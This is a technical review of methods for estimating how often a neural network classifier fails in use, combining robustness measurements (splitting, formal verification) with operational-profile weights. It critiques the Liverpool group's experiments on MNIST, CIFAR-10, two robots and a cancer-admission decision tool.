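If five levels each keep 10% of the inputs and the classifier misclassifies 25% of the inputs in the sixth round, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.25$, or 2.5 in a million. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six levels.

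Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 questions about a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification can answer all of them, and it shows that some input makes the network fail in 172 cases and none does in the other 328. Splitting found a failing input in all 172 cases, typically in about three seconds per run. Simple sampling missed the 8 cases with the rarest failures, even with 10 billion samples for each.

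#### What splitting costs

Each of the six levels requires many runs of the network. Dong and colleagues, who use splitting for their image experiments, give the amount of computation as the number of levels times the number of samples per level. That leaves out step 4, where moving the copies once takes 10 million runs with the settings of Webb and colleagues, $N$ = 10,000 and $M$ = 1,000.

The table compares how many runs each method needs for the same accuracy (own calculation). It assumes that the moved copies are as good as independent samples, which makes splitting look more efficient than it is.

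| True $\lambda_i$ | Levels | Standard error | Runs with splitting | Runs with simple sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 6 | 7% | 50 million | 185 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 9% | 80 million | 120 billion |

When $\lambda_i$ is one in a million, splitting with these settings reduces the work by a factor of less than four. The saving is larger for rarer failures, because each tenfold drop in $\lambda_i$ adds only one level.

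*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) describes a version that reduces the number of network runs much further. At each step, it replaces only the input with the lowest $g$, using a moved copy of another input. The user chooses a critical probability and an error level, which determine the maximum number of steps. For a critical probability of 1 in 10 billion and an error level of 1%, two inputs and 64 steps are enough, which takes about 3,200 runs of the network at about 50 moves per step. If the true failure probability is above the critical value, the procedure will wrongly pass the region at most 1% of the time, provided that each copy is moved enough times to become independent of the original.

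This is a good pass-or-fail test, but with so few inputs it gives a poor estimate. With two inputs, each step halves the estimate. If the true probability is one in a million, at least half of all runs will give an estimate below one in 100 million (own calculation). The average over many runs is right only because a few runs give estimates that are much too high. An assessor who needs a number for the weighted sum should use many more inputs, or use the critical probability as an upper bound for regions that pass.

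#### What a zero from splitting means

If a cell contains no mistakes, the levels never reach zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and report zero. Tit and colleagues point out that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of exactly zero from one that is too small to estimate.

The true probability may even be above the threshold. Suppose the classifier fails only in a small pocket of the cell, and $g$ is low around it. The inputs kept after the first few levels will be elsewhere, and short random steps from them may never reach the pocket. More steps reduce this risk. In Webb and colleagues' experiments, images with more pixel values needed more steps for the same accuracy. They could check their estimates against simple sampling only where failures were common enough for it to find.

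A single run of splitting also gives no estimate of its variance. Zhao and colleagues left the variance out of their image experiments because the original paper, by Webb and colleagues, gave no formula for it. Repeating the run would provide an estimate, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of runs. Webb and colleagues used 30 runs to draw their error bars.

### Formal verification

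A verification tool computes lower and upper bounds on the network's scores that hold for every input in a region. If the lower bound for the right label is above the upper bound for every other label, the classifier is right throughout the region.

Easily computed limits are usually too loose. Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0,x)$, which is $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Suppose the right label's lead over its rival is $\max(0,x) - x + 0.1$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The first term is at least 0 and the second at least −1, so the lead is at least −0.9, which doesn't rule out a wrong label. The tool can then split the problem at $x = 0$. For negative $x$, the lead is $0.1 - x$, which is more than 0.1. For positive $x$, the first two terms cancel, and the lead is exactly 0.1. The lead is positive in both halves, so the right label always wins.

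This strategy is called *branch and bound*. It can settle any question about such a network if it has enough time, but each unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases.

#### How large a network can the tools handle?

Developers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters. The largest classifies photographs with 150,528 pixel values. The same network was also the largest in the previous year's list, published in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

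The number of parameters is a poor guide to what the tools can prove, because a question about a large network can be easy. For example, some of the 18 questions about the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers are a more recent type of image classifier, and the two in the 2026 competition have at most 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them small so that they could be verified.

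A better guide is a set of six image classifiers that the competition's organisers describe, all trained so that tools could prove them robust. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 test images on each network. The table shows two of the six, both of which classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

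| Largest change to any pixel value | Images classified correctly | Correct, with proof for the whole region | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The network in the second row misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary test images, so a classifier that is easier to verify may be much less reliable.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Even a tool without bugs may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, when the network in use rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to the boundary between right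 and wrong can depend on such details.

### From a proof to a cell failure probability

A proof for the whole cell makes $\lambda_i$ exactly zero. Often the proof covers only part of it. Let $s$ be the probability that an input from the cell falls in the proved part, and $q$ the failure probability in the rest. Then

$$\lambda_i = s \times 0 + (1-s)\,q \;\le\; 1-s$$

If the proof covers 99% of the cell's probability, $\lambda_i$ is at most 0.01. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. both write that $\lambda_i$ can conservatively be set to the proportion of the cell covered by the robust region, which is $s$. This appears to be a slip for $1-s$, because their formula would give a failure probability of 0.99 to a cell that is 99% proved.

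Even the corrected rule is of little use for images if inputs are uniformly distributed within the region. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the regions for CIFAR-10 extend 0.1 in each direction on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. A proof for changes of up to 8 covers about 31% of that distance. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the proof covers only $0.31^{3072}$ of the volume, which is less than $10^{-1500}$. Even a proof that covered 99% of the distance in every direction would cover only 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume (own calculation), because in so many dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. Unless the proof covers the entire region, the bound on $\lambda_i$ will be practically 1.

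#### Combining proof and sampling

Partial proofs are much more useful in few dimensions, especially when combined with sampling. If a proof covers 99% of the cell's probability and 1,000 random samples from the rest contain no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda_i$ is 0.01 × 0.003, or 0.00003.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a method of this type. It first computes a region that is certain to contain all the failures, then concentrates the samples there and corrects the estimate for this. If the region has 1% of the cell's probability, a $\lambda_i$ of one in a million over the whole cell corresponds to a failure probability of one in 10,000 inside the region. Estimating $\lambda_i$ to within 10% then takes about a million samples instead of 100 million (own calculation).

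*Probabilistic verification*, a more recent approach, gives a guaranteed range instead of a statistical estimate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into pieces and looks for pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe pieces have a total probability of $s$ and the unsafe ones $u$, the failure probability lies between $u$ and $1-s$. The method uses samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and refines the pieces in an order that depends on their probability.

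*BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to a related problem. It checks whether a network keeps the right answer with at least a given probability when normally distributed noise is added to a correctly classified input. The main experiments set that probability at 95%, so they tested only whether the failure probability was at most 5%, which is a much weaker guarantee than one in a million. Within a limit of two minutes per problem, the method's answers matched those of PV, another recent method, while two older methods left some problems undecided.

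### How are inputs distributed within a cell?

Sampling and probabilistic verification both require a distribution of inputs within the cell. Dong and colleagues assume that this distribution is uniform. The assumption is probably harmless in the Siemens example, where the cells are tiny and each input has only two coordinates. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that uniform distributions within cells are common, because inputs that are very close together should differ only by noise. They add that real images vary in ways such as lighting, and that a safety case would have to justify the assumption.

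For images, the difference is large. Uniform sampling changes every pixel value independently, so the changes nearly cancel out over the whole image. In a CIFAR-10 region that extends 0.1 in each direction, the average change over all 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Better lighting might raise every value by 0.05, which keeps the image well inside the region but puts its average change 48 standard deviations from what uniform sampling produces (own calculation). A classifier could mislabel every such image and still make no mistakes on billions of uniform samples. Uniform sampling can also overestimate the failure probability, if the classifier mislabels speckled images that no camera would take.

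Most research has nevertheless used pixel noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 13 lines of work on estimating this type of robustness. Ten use noise of this general kind, two use changes such as rotation and translation, and one changes the characters in a text prompt.

Rotation, translation and lighting can each be described by a few numbers. The assessor can sample those numbers as they would vary in use and generate the corresponding images. With so few dimensions, partial proofs become useful again. One benchmark in the verification competition attaches a generative model to a handwritten-digit classifier, and the tool must prove that the classifier is correct on a range of slanted versions of a digit. The result is only as realistic as the generative model. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but only movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

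#### Allowing for several possible distributions

An assessor who does not know the local distribution can look for a bound on the failure probability that holds for a set of distributions. A simple example is the set of distributions whose density is nowhere more than $b$ times the uniform density. The failure probability $\lambda_i$ is then at most $b$ times its value under uniform sampling. If that value is one in a million and $b$ is 10, $\lambda_i$ is at most one in 100,000. But no finite $b$ covers a pure change in lighting, because the images it produces lie along a single line, which has zero volume in the region.

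*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) bounds failures using *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. If the highest 1% of values of $g$ average less than zero, fewer than 1% of inputs can be mistakes. Worst-case CVaR is the highest such average that any distribution in the chosen set could produce, so the bound holds for all of them.

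Allowing a larger set of distributions weakens the bound. If the set includes every possible distribution within the cell, a single mislabelled input raises the bound to 1, because every input encountered in use might be that one. The bound is zero for every distribution only if the classifier is proved correct on the whole cell.

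## What happened when the method was tried?

The Liverpool group has published results for three sets of artificial points, two standard image collections, two robots and a medical decision tool. The trials on artificial points are the simplest because an assessor can test every cell.

### Three sets of artificial points

For its challenge, Siemens chose a region of the unit square and labelled points red inside it and green outside. All the labels are therefore correct, which is rarely true of real data. According to the rules, a bound of 1 in 1,000 might be low enough for some safety-related uses.

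Dong and colleagues applied their method to these points and to two other artificial datasets: DS-1, where the points are sparse, and DS-2, where they are dense. The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Unweighted cell average | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
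| DS-1 | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| DS-2 | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens example, the unweighted cell average is much lower than the test error, and Dong and colleagues conclude from this that the classifier is robust. They interpret the other two rows the same way. In their view, classifiers of two-dimensional points are much more robust than image classifiers, and the estimate of $\lambda$ is a middle point between the cell average and the test error.

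The test error is 3.7 times the weighted sum in the Siemens example, 9.7 times in DS-1 and 1.5 times in DS-2, but robustness can't explain this gap. The method assumes that the collected data are a sample from the operational profile. If the test points are too, the test error and the weighted sum both estimate the same $\lambda$, and both should be lower for a more robust classifier.

Bad luck in the test set is an unlikely explanation, at least for DS-1. If $\lambda$ were 0.0083, a test set of 100 points would contain 8 or more mistakes about two times in a million (own calculation). An error of 0.08 would be even less likely with a larger test set.

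Errors in the cell weights cannot fully explain the gap either. The estimate of $\lambda$ equals the unweighted cell average multiplied by a factor that measures how much more common than average the failing cells are. In the Siemens example, this factor is 1.6, and it would have to be 6.0 to reach the test error. With a bell-curve kernel and a bandwidth of 0.2, the fitted density cannot exceed $1/(2\pi \times 0.2^2)$, or about 4. Even if every failure lay where the density was highest, the estimate would stay below 0.012 (own calculation). For DS-1, the factor would have to be 10, but Dong and colleagues describe its profile as relatively flat, which would put the factor close to 1.

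The cell failure probabilities are therefore the most likely cause. In the Siemens example, the group labelled cells using the classifier's own training set, on which the classifier makes almost no mistakes. Most of the other cells contain no labelled point, so the method takes the classifier's majority output there as correct, which hides any mistake that fills a whole cell. The gap is smallest for DS-2, which has the most data.

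The students who entered the Siemens contest were also too optimistic. In more than half of the 32 entries, the classifier did worse on fresh points than its team had predicted. No team found a theoretical argument that its classifier met the target of 1 in 1,000.

### Do the printed upper bounds fit the formula?

Dong and colleagues also report a variance and a 97.5% upper bound for each dataset. By their formula, the bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table compares the printed bounds with bounds calculated for this report under two readings of the variance column.

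| Dataset | Printed "variance" | Printed bound | Bound if the column holds variances | Bound if it holds standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 0.004899 |
| DS-1 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 0.008317 |
| DS-2 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 0.005253 |

Allowing for rounding, the printed bounds fit the formula only if the column holds standard deviations. If it does hold variances, the group forgot to take the square root, and the first bound should be 0.0088.

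For the Siemens example, it is possible to tell which reading is right. Each cell adds its weight times its failure probability to the sum. This product lies between 0 and the largest possible weight, $w_{\max}$. A quantity that lies between 0 and $w_{\max}$ and has mean $\mu$ cannot have a variance above $\mu\,w_{\max}$. Adding this up over independent cells gives

$$V[\lambda] \le w_{\max}\,E[\lambda]$$

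The density is at most about 4 and each cell has an area of 0.000016, so $w_{\max}$ is about 0.000064. The variance is then at most 0.000064 × 0.0049, or about 0.0000003 (own calculation). The printed figure is more than ten times that, so it must be a standard deviation with the wrong heading. The bound of 0.0049 follows from the formula.

But this bound is only 0.000008 above the estimate, while the test error is 0.0131 above it, about 1,600 times as far. The formula treats the errors in 62,500 cells as independent, so they almost cancel out. The bound therefore allows for some random error, but not for a mistake that affects many cells in the same direction, such as a poor rule for labelling them.

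### What changes for images?

Images have too many cells to test, so in 2022 the group fitted the profile to compressed images and tested only $k$ regions around their reconstructions. The experiments used MNIST (70,000 small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 photographs). The autoencoder compressed each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. The density at each compressed image became the weight of its region. Each region is a *norm ball*, the set of all images in which every pixel value is within a fixed radius of the reconstruction's. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

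Both radii are slightly below the estimated $r$, which is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. This is meant to ensure that every image in a ball has the same true label. But the $r$-separation argument concerns distances from the original, labeled image, and the ball surrounds a reconstruction. A CIFAR-10 ball with a radius of 0.1 stays within 0.106 of the original only if no pixel value in the reconstruction is off by more than 0.006, which is about 1.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (own calculation). An autoencoder that compresses 3,072 numbers into 16 will rarely be that accurate.

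The weights may also be inaccurate. In the unit square, density times area gives the probability that the next input falls in a cell. With images, the density is defined over the compressed space, but the balls are in pixel space. Balls of equal size in pixel space may correspond to different volumes in the compressed space, so the density at a ball's centre isn't necessarily proportional to the ball's probability.

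#### The 2021 version

In the 2021 workshop paper, Zhao and colleagues evaluated only the cells with the highest weights, instead of choosing regions at random. This uses the computing time on the most common inputs but leaves out rare ones, and a classifier may fail mostly on those. In the earlier example with four cells, an assessor who tested only the two most common cells would estimate a failure probability of 0.0019, even after rescaling those cells' weights to add up to 1. The correct figure is 0.0136 (own calculation).

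Selecting cells in this way also means the assessor can't calculate a sampling error. Random selection was meant to solve that problem by letting the assessor work out how much the estimate would vary if different cells were chosen.

### Results for MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the 2022 experiments, the group trained two classifiers on each collection, one with ordinary training and one with *adversarial training*. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a version altered to make the classifier more likely to get it wrong. In these experiments, each image was altered in ten small steps. The MNIST network has about 200,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 15 million.

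| Classifier | Test error | Estimate of $\lambda$, 2021 | Estimate of $\lambda$, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.037 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.234 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | | 0.0968 |

The two versions of the method gave very different estimates of $\lambda$ for MNIST. The ordinary classifier had a test error of 0.0235 in both papers, but the 2021 estimate was somewhat above that error and the 2022 estimate was one-fiftieth of it, a 78-fold difference. For CIFAR-10, both estimates were far above the test error, which was 0.0853 in the first paper and 0.0854 in the second.

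#### Which CIFAR-10 classifier is more reliable?

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary classifier makes 854 mistakes and the adversarially trained one makes 1,628. The method reverses this ranking, estimating that the ordinary classifier would make 3,152 mistakes in 10,000 inputs and the adversarially trained one would make 968. Dong and colleagues see this as evidence that adversarial training is effective, because the gain in robustness outweighs the loss of accuracy.

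That is right only if inputs in use resemble the contents of the balls, which are blurry reconstructions with independent noise on every pixel value. If they resemble the test images instead, someone who chose a classifier by the estimated $\lambda$ would pick the one that makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected images represent future use. If they do, the test error is the more direct measurement, because it involves no reconstructions or added noise.

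The 70,000 balls for an MNIST classifier take about 8 hours of computing time, at 0.43 seconds per ball. The 25,000 balls for a CIFAR-10 classifier take about 47 hours, at 6.74 seconds per ball (own calculation).

#### A look inside single balls

The group also compared its local measurements with those of DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's output, and AI2, a formal verification tool. The table gives the results around one image from each collection.

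| Classifier | Radius of ball | Failure probability in the ball | Smallest change DeepFool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.3151 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | $1.93 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.7912 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | $1.92 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.2145 |

AI2 could not prove robustness in any of the four cases. DeepFool found a failing image inside the ball only for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. For the others, the smallest change it found was larger than the radius, though DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest change that exists.

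Failure probabilities such as $10^{-19}$ apply only to uniform noise. Across MNIST, DeepFool needed an average change of 0.1979 to fool the ordinary classifier, well below the radius of 0.3. Many of the balls must therefore contain images that the classifier mislabels, even though its estimated $\lambda$ is below 1 in 2,000. Random noise hardly ever produces such images, but an attacker or an unusual camera fault might.

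If other balls are like these four, most have a failure probability that is either practically zero or quite large. The near-zero probabilities would add almost nothing to the average, however accurately splitting measures them. The estimate of $\lambda$ would depend almost entirely on the share of balls with frequent failures and on their weights. Simple sampling with a few hundred inputs per ball would measure the large probabilities well enough.

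### Why does weighting by density count it twice?

The low estimate for MNIST has much to do with how the 2022 version combines its balls. Suppose that a random selection picks ball $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the assessor gives it the weight $w_i$. As the number of selected balls grows, the weighted average tends to

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_i p_i\,w_i}$$

This equals the true $\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$ for every possible set of failure probabilities $\lambda_i$ only if $p_i w_i$ is proportional to $Op_i$, the probability that the next input falls in region $i$.

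In the 2022 experiments, the balls surround collected images, so $p_i$ is already proportional to $Op_i$ if those images represent use. Weighting by density brings in $Op_i$ a second time, and the estimate tends to

$$\frac{\sum_i Op_i^2\,\lambda_i}{\sum_i Op_i^2}$$

Take two regions of equal size (own calculation). The first receives 90% of inputs and has a failure probability of 0.001. The second receives 10% and has a failure probability of 0.1. The true $\lambda$ is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. The estimate instead tends to

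$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.1}{0.81 + 0.01} = 0.0022$$

This is about a fifth of the true figure. More balls would only bring the estimate closer to 0.0022, so although the group's curves level off as $k$ grows, that is no evidence that they converge to the right value.

The estimate is too low if the classifier does better on common inputs, as it usually does because it saw more of them in training, and too high if it does worse on them. If all regions are equally common, there is no error.

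#### How large is the effect in the experiments?

Dong and colleagues also plotted the plain average over the selected balls, which avoids the double counting. For the ordinary MNIST classifier, they report that this average settled above the test error of 0.0235, while the weighted estimate is 0.00047. The average and the estimate differ only in their weights, so the weighting lowered the result by a factor of at least 50 (own calculation).

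Dong and colleagues noticed the difference and attributed it to a very unbalanced operational profile. Double counting causes the most error when the profile is unbalanced. In 8 dimensions, the density in a tight cluster of similar digits can be many times the density around an oddly written one, and classifiers tend to fail on the oddly written ones. For CIFAR-10, the fitted profile was flatter, and the weighted and plain averages were closer together.

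#### When would the weighting be right?

Selecting cells uniformly from the whole input space would make every $p_i$ equal, so the weights would be correct. The slides of Zhao's 2021 talk describe such a design, with a limited sample of cells and weights taken from the profile. This design works in the unit square, but almost every cell in the space of possible images contains only noise, so a uniform selection would practically never include a recognisable picture. Dong and colleagues used balls around collected images as a practical substitute, and warned that sampling this way could introduce bias.

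Weighting is also right if the data deliberately differ from use and the weights correct for the difference. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of images of common and rare road signs, and knows from a vehicle log how often each sign occurs. Weighting each sign's results by its frequency in the log would make the sign count in proportion to how often it occurs in use. In general, the correct weight is the frequency in use divided by the frequency of selection. A density fitted to the balanced images would not help, because it contains no information about use.

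### Is the choice of balls the main source of uncertainty?

For images, the method's variance formula includes only the uncertainty from selecting $k$ balls. Dong and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the estimates of the weights and failure probabilities are fairly reliable and $k$ is much smaller than the number of available balls.

The second condition did not hold for MNIST. The group used 70,000 balls, the same as the number of images in the collection. Since 60,000 of those were training images, most of the balls seem to have surrounded images the classifier had already learned from. That would tend to lower the estimate, and the formula has no term for this effect.

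The sampling error in the experiments was also too small to be the main source of uncertainty. Failure probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the formula's variance is at most $E[\lambda](1-E[\lambda])/(k-1)$. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with an estimate of 0.3152 and 25,000 balls, this gives a standard deviation of at most 0.003 and a 97.5% upper bound no higher than 0.321 (own calculation). But the estimate rose by 0.08 between the 2021 and 2022 versions of the method. For MNIST, the standard deviation is at most 0.00008, or 17% of the estimate, while the choice of weights alone changes the result by a factor of 50 or more.

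The formula understates even the sampling error when the weights are very uneven, because it divides by $k-1$ as if every ball had the same influence. If 1% of the 70,000 balls shared nearly all the weight equally, the estimate would depend on about 700 balls, and its standard deviation would be ten times what the formula gives (own calculation). A few balls with large weights might also explain why the variance for MNIST fluctuated as the group added more balls.

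### Two robots and a medical tool

#### A simulated underwater vehicle

The first robot is an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. The group simulated one of its own laboratory vehicles in a model of its wave tank. The vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. It used YOLOv3, a neural network that finds and labels objects in an image, and the group collected the training images in a larger simulated pool.

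Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to 8. The balls had a radius of 0.06. The estimated $\lambda$ was lower after adversarial training, and the group concluded that the method had captured the improvement in robustness. The fitted profile was fairly flat, so double counting should have had little effect.

*Average precision* scores a detector from 0 to 1 on how well it finds every object of a type without raising false alarms. The mean over the six objects fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images, and the score for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Dong and colleagues list reliable docking as one of four mission requirements, but a single $\lambda$ for all objects does not show that the vehicle had become worse at recognising the cage.

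Several features of the study limit what it can show about a real mission. The group removed images that contained more than one type of object. The reliability claim covers only the label given when an object first comes into view, not whether the vehicle locates the object correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it. The group also had no numerical safety target to compare $\lambda$ with. Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but say the data are lacking.

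#### A real ground vehicle

The second robot, a wheeled vehicle called Jackal, operated in a physical test area and had to recognise five traffic signs, again with YOLOv3. Adversarial training did much more harm here. The group reported that mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81 on training images and from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. The score for one-way signs dropped from 0.99 to 0.52.

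Dong and colleagues concluded from the estimates of $\lambda$ that adversarial training may harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. This is encouraging for the method because it shows that the estimate doesn't automatically favour the more robust model. But they didn't compare the estimates with the number of mistakes the vehicle made on later drives, so we can't tell from the study whether either estimate was close to the true failure probability.

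#### A decision tool for cancer patients

The study tested the method on CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The version tested is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. In a comparison using 100,000 samples, the method and simple random sampling gave equivalent estimates. When the changes to the inputs were very small, the method found rare failures more easily than random sampling did.

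This is a useful check of the sampling procedure. But the experiment perturbs patients' data within a radius that the assessor chooses, and the estimated failure probability grows with that radius. Dong and colleagues consider this intuitive, since larger disturbances cause more uncertainty. However, the true failure probability $\lambda$ depends only on the tool and its patients, and the exact weighted sum is the same for cells of any size. If the estimate changes with the radius, the assessor must show which radius matches the variation in real patients' data.

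### Later work

Later studies have made more use of operational profiles than of small cells. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, but their method for language models uses broad domains and sub-domains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) starts from observations of a classifier in operation. It treats each classification as one demand drawn from a stable operational profile. The failure probability is the probability of a false positive plus that of a false negative. Evidence from before operation affects only the assessor's starting beliefs. Robustness results could inform those beliefs, much as the 2020 safety framework proposed.

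A 2025 guide to probabilistic robustness by Zhao, a co-author of both papers on the method, still lists rigorous methods and case studies for whole systems as open problems. In the 2026 article on language models, Zhao proposes that assessors check whether an operational profile helps predict outcomes in later operation, and that they similarly test estimates of local robustness on held-back variations from real use. The article presents these tests as part of a research plan and describes validating the combined approach as an open task.

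## Does the data represent future use?

The estimates in the previous section rest on the assumption that the collected data are a random sample from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues make this assumption to simplify their explanation and acknowledge that it may fail in practice.

In the four-cell example, suppose an assessor collected the data in one place and the same classifier now works in another, where the difficult cell D is four times as common (own calculation).

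| Cell | Failure probability | Weight in the data | Weight in use | Mistakes per 10,000 inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 30 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 400 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 444 |

The failure probability $\lambda$ rises from 0.0136 to 0.0444, although the classifier has not changed. Further testing with the old mix of inputs would not reveal the increase. A million labelled inputs from that mix would give a 95% interval from 0.0134 to 0.0138, when the true value is now about three times as high. Zhao argues that the same is true of language models, where more observations reduce sampling error but do not correct an unrepresentative profile.

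### Why data and use differ

The mismatch is often deliberate, because developers balance their data, especially if they don't yet know the profile or expect it to change. CIFAR-10, for instance, has 6,000 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, including frogs and trucks, but hardly any camera photographs frogs and trucks equally often. In the four-cell example, an assessor using a balanced dataset would get the unweighted cell average instead of $\lambda$.

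Rare conditions may be missing from the data. If 0.1% of the images in use show a road sign covered in snow, a random sample needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one (own calculation). If the developers collected all their images in summer, a larger sample would not solve the problem.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, also warn that the profile may change after deployment. If users start sending a different mix of inputs, the assessor needs new cell weights but can keep the old cell failure probabilities, as long as the inputs within each cell stay the same. If the developer installs a new version of the classifier, the assessor must measure the failure probabilities again but can keep the weights.

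The assumption that past data represents future use fails when someone attacks the classifier, because attackers choose inputs that it gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious attacks from their work on the grounds that a distribution over inputs describes attackers' behavior poorly.

### How far can a wrong profile shift the estimate?

There is a simple limit on the error (own calculation). Let $p_i$ be the weight of cell $i$ in the data and $q_i$ its weight in use. If the cell failure probabilities $\lambda_i$ are the same in both, then

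$$\lambda_{\text{use}} - \lambda_{\text{data}} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\lambda_i$$

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so whatever weight some cells gain, others must lose. Call the total gain $T$. The cells that gain weight add at most $T\lambda_{\max}$ to the failure probability, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest failure probability of any cell. The cells that lose weight take away at least $T\lambda_{\min}$. The same argument works in the other direction, and so

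$$|\lambda_{\text{use}} - \lambda_{\text{data}}| \;\le\; T\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}), \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$$

Statisticians call $T$ the *total variation distance* between the two profiles. It is the share of inputs that would have to move to a different cell to turn one profile into the other. In the example, $T$ is 0.20 and the failure probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.2, so the error is at most 0.20 × 0.199 = 0.0398. The actual error is 0.0308, which is below the limit mainly because a quarter of the shifted inputs went to cell C instead of cell D.

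If the mix of inputs within the cells also changes, the assessor can apply the same argument to individual inputs, calculating $T$ over inputs instead of cells. Each input either fails or doesn't, so the range is 1 and the error can be as large as $T$.

The limit is a product, so a wrong profile has little effect on $\lambda$ if the classifier fails about equally often in every cell. Improving the worst cell therefore both lowers $\lambda$ and makes it less sensitive to errors in the profile. If the developers reduced cell D's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.02, the same shift in use could change $\lambda$ by no more than 0.0038.

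#### A claim of one in 10,000

When the target failure probability is very low, a small error in the operational profile can make the claim false. Suppose a sign reader has a $\lambda$ of 0.00005 on the collected images, half the target of 0.0001. The images include no snow-covered signs, all of which the classifier misreads. If such signs make up 0.1% of use, $\lambda$ in use is 0.999 × 0.00005 + 0.001, or about 0.00105, more than ten times the target. Even if the classifier misread only one in ten of them, $\lambda$ would be about 0.00015, still above the target (own calculation).

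Similarly, if one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker who can always find a failing image, that alone adds about 0.001 to the failure probability. For the sign reader to meet its target whatever inputs the profile is missing, the profile would have to be right to within about 0.005% of use, and few people know how a product is used that precisely.

### Learning how people use the system

The most direct remedy is to log the inputs that the system receives. The inputs don't need labels, because a profile describes only inputs, and Dong and colleagues consider the task manageable for that reason. But logging requires a system already in use, a similar earlier product, or a trial in which the camera records while the classifier controls nothing.

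The assessor must also be able to tell which group an input belongs to from the input alone. Tunctürk and colleagues grouped chemicals by their number of official hazard statements, but that number is part of what the system is supposed to find out. To sort a real log into these groups, they would need a substitute that is visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. Logs can also have gaps. Zhao notes that important groups may have few entries, that privacy rules limit what a company can learn about individual users, and that recorded feedback may be selective.

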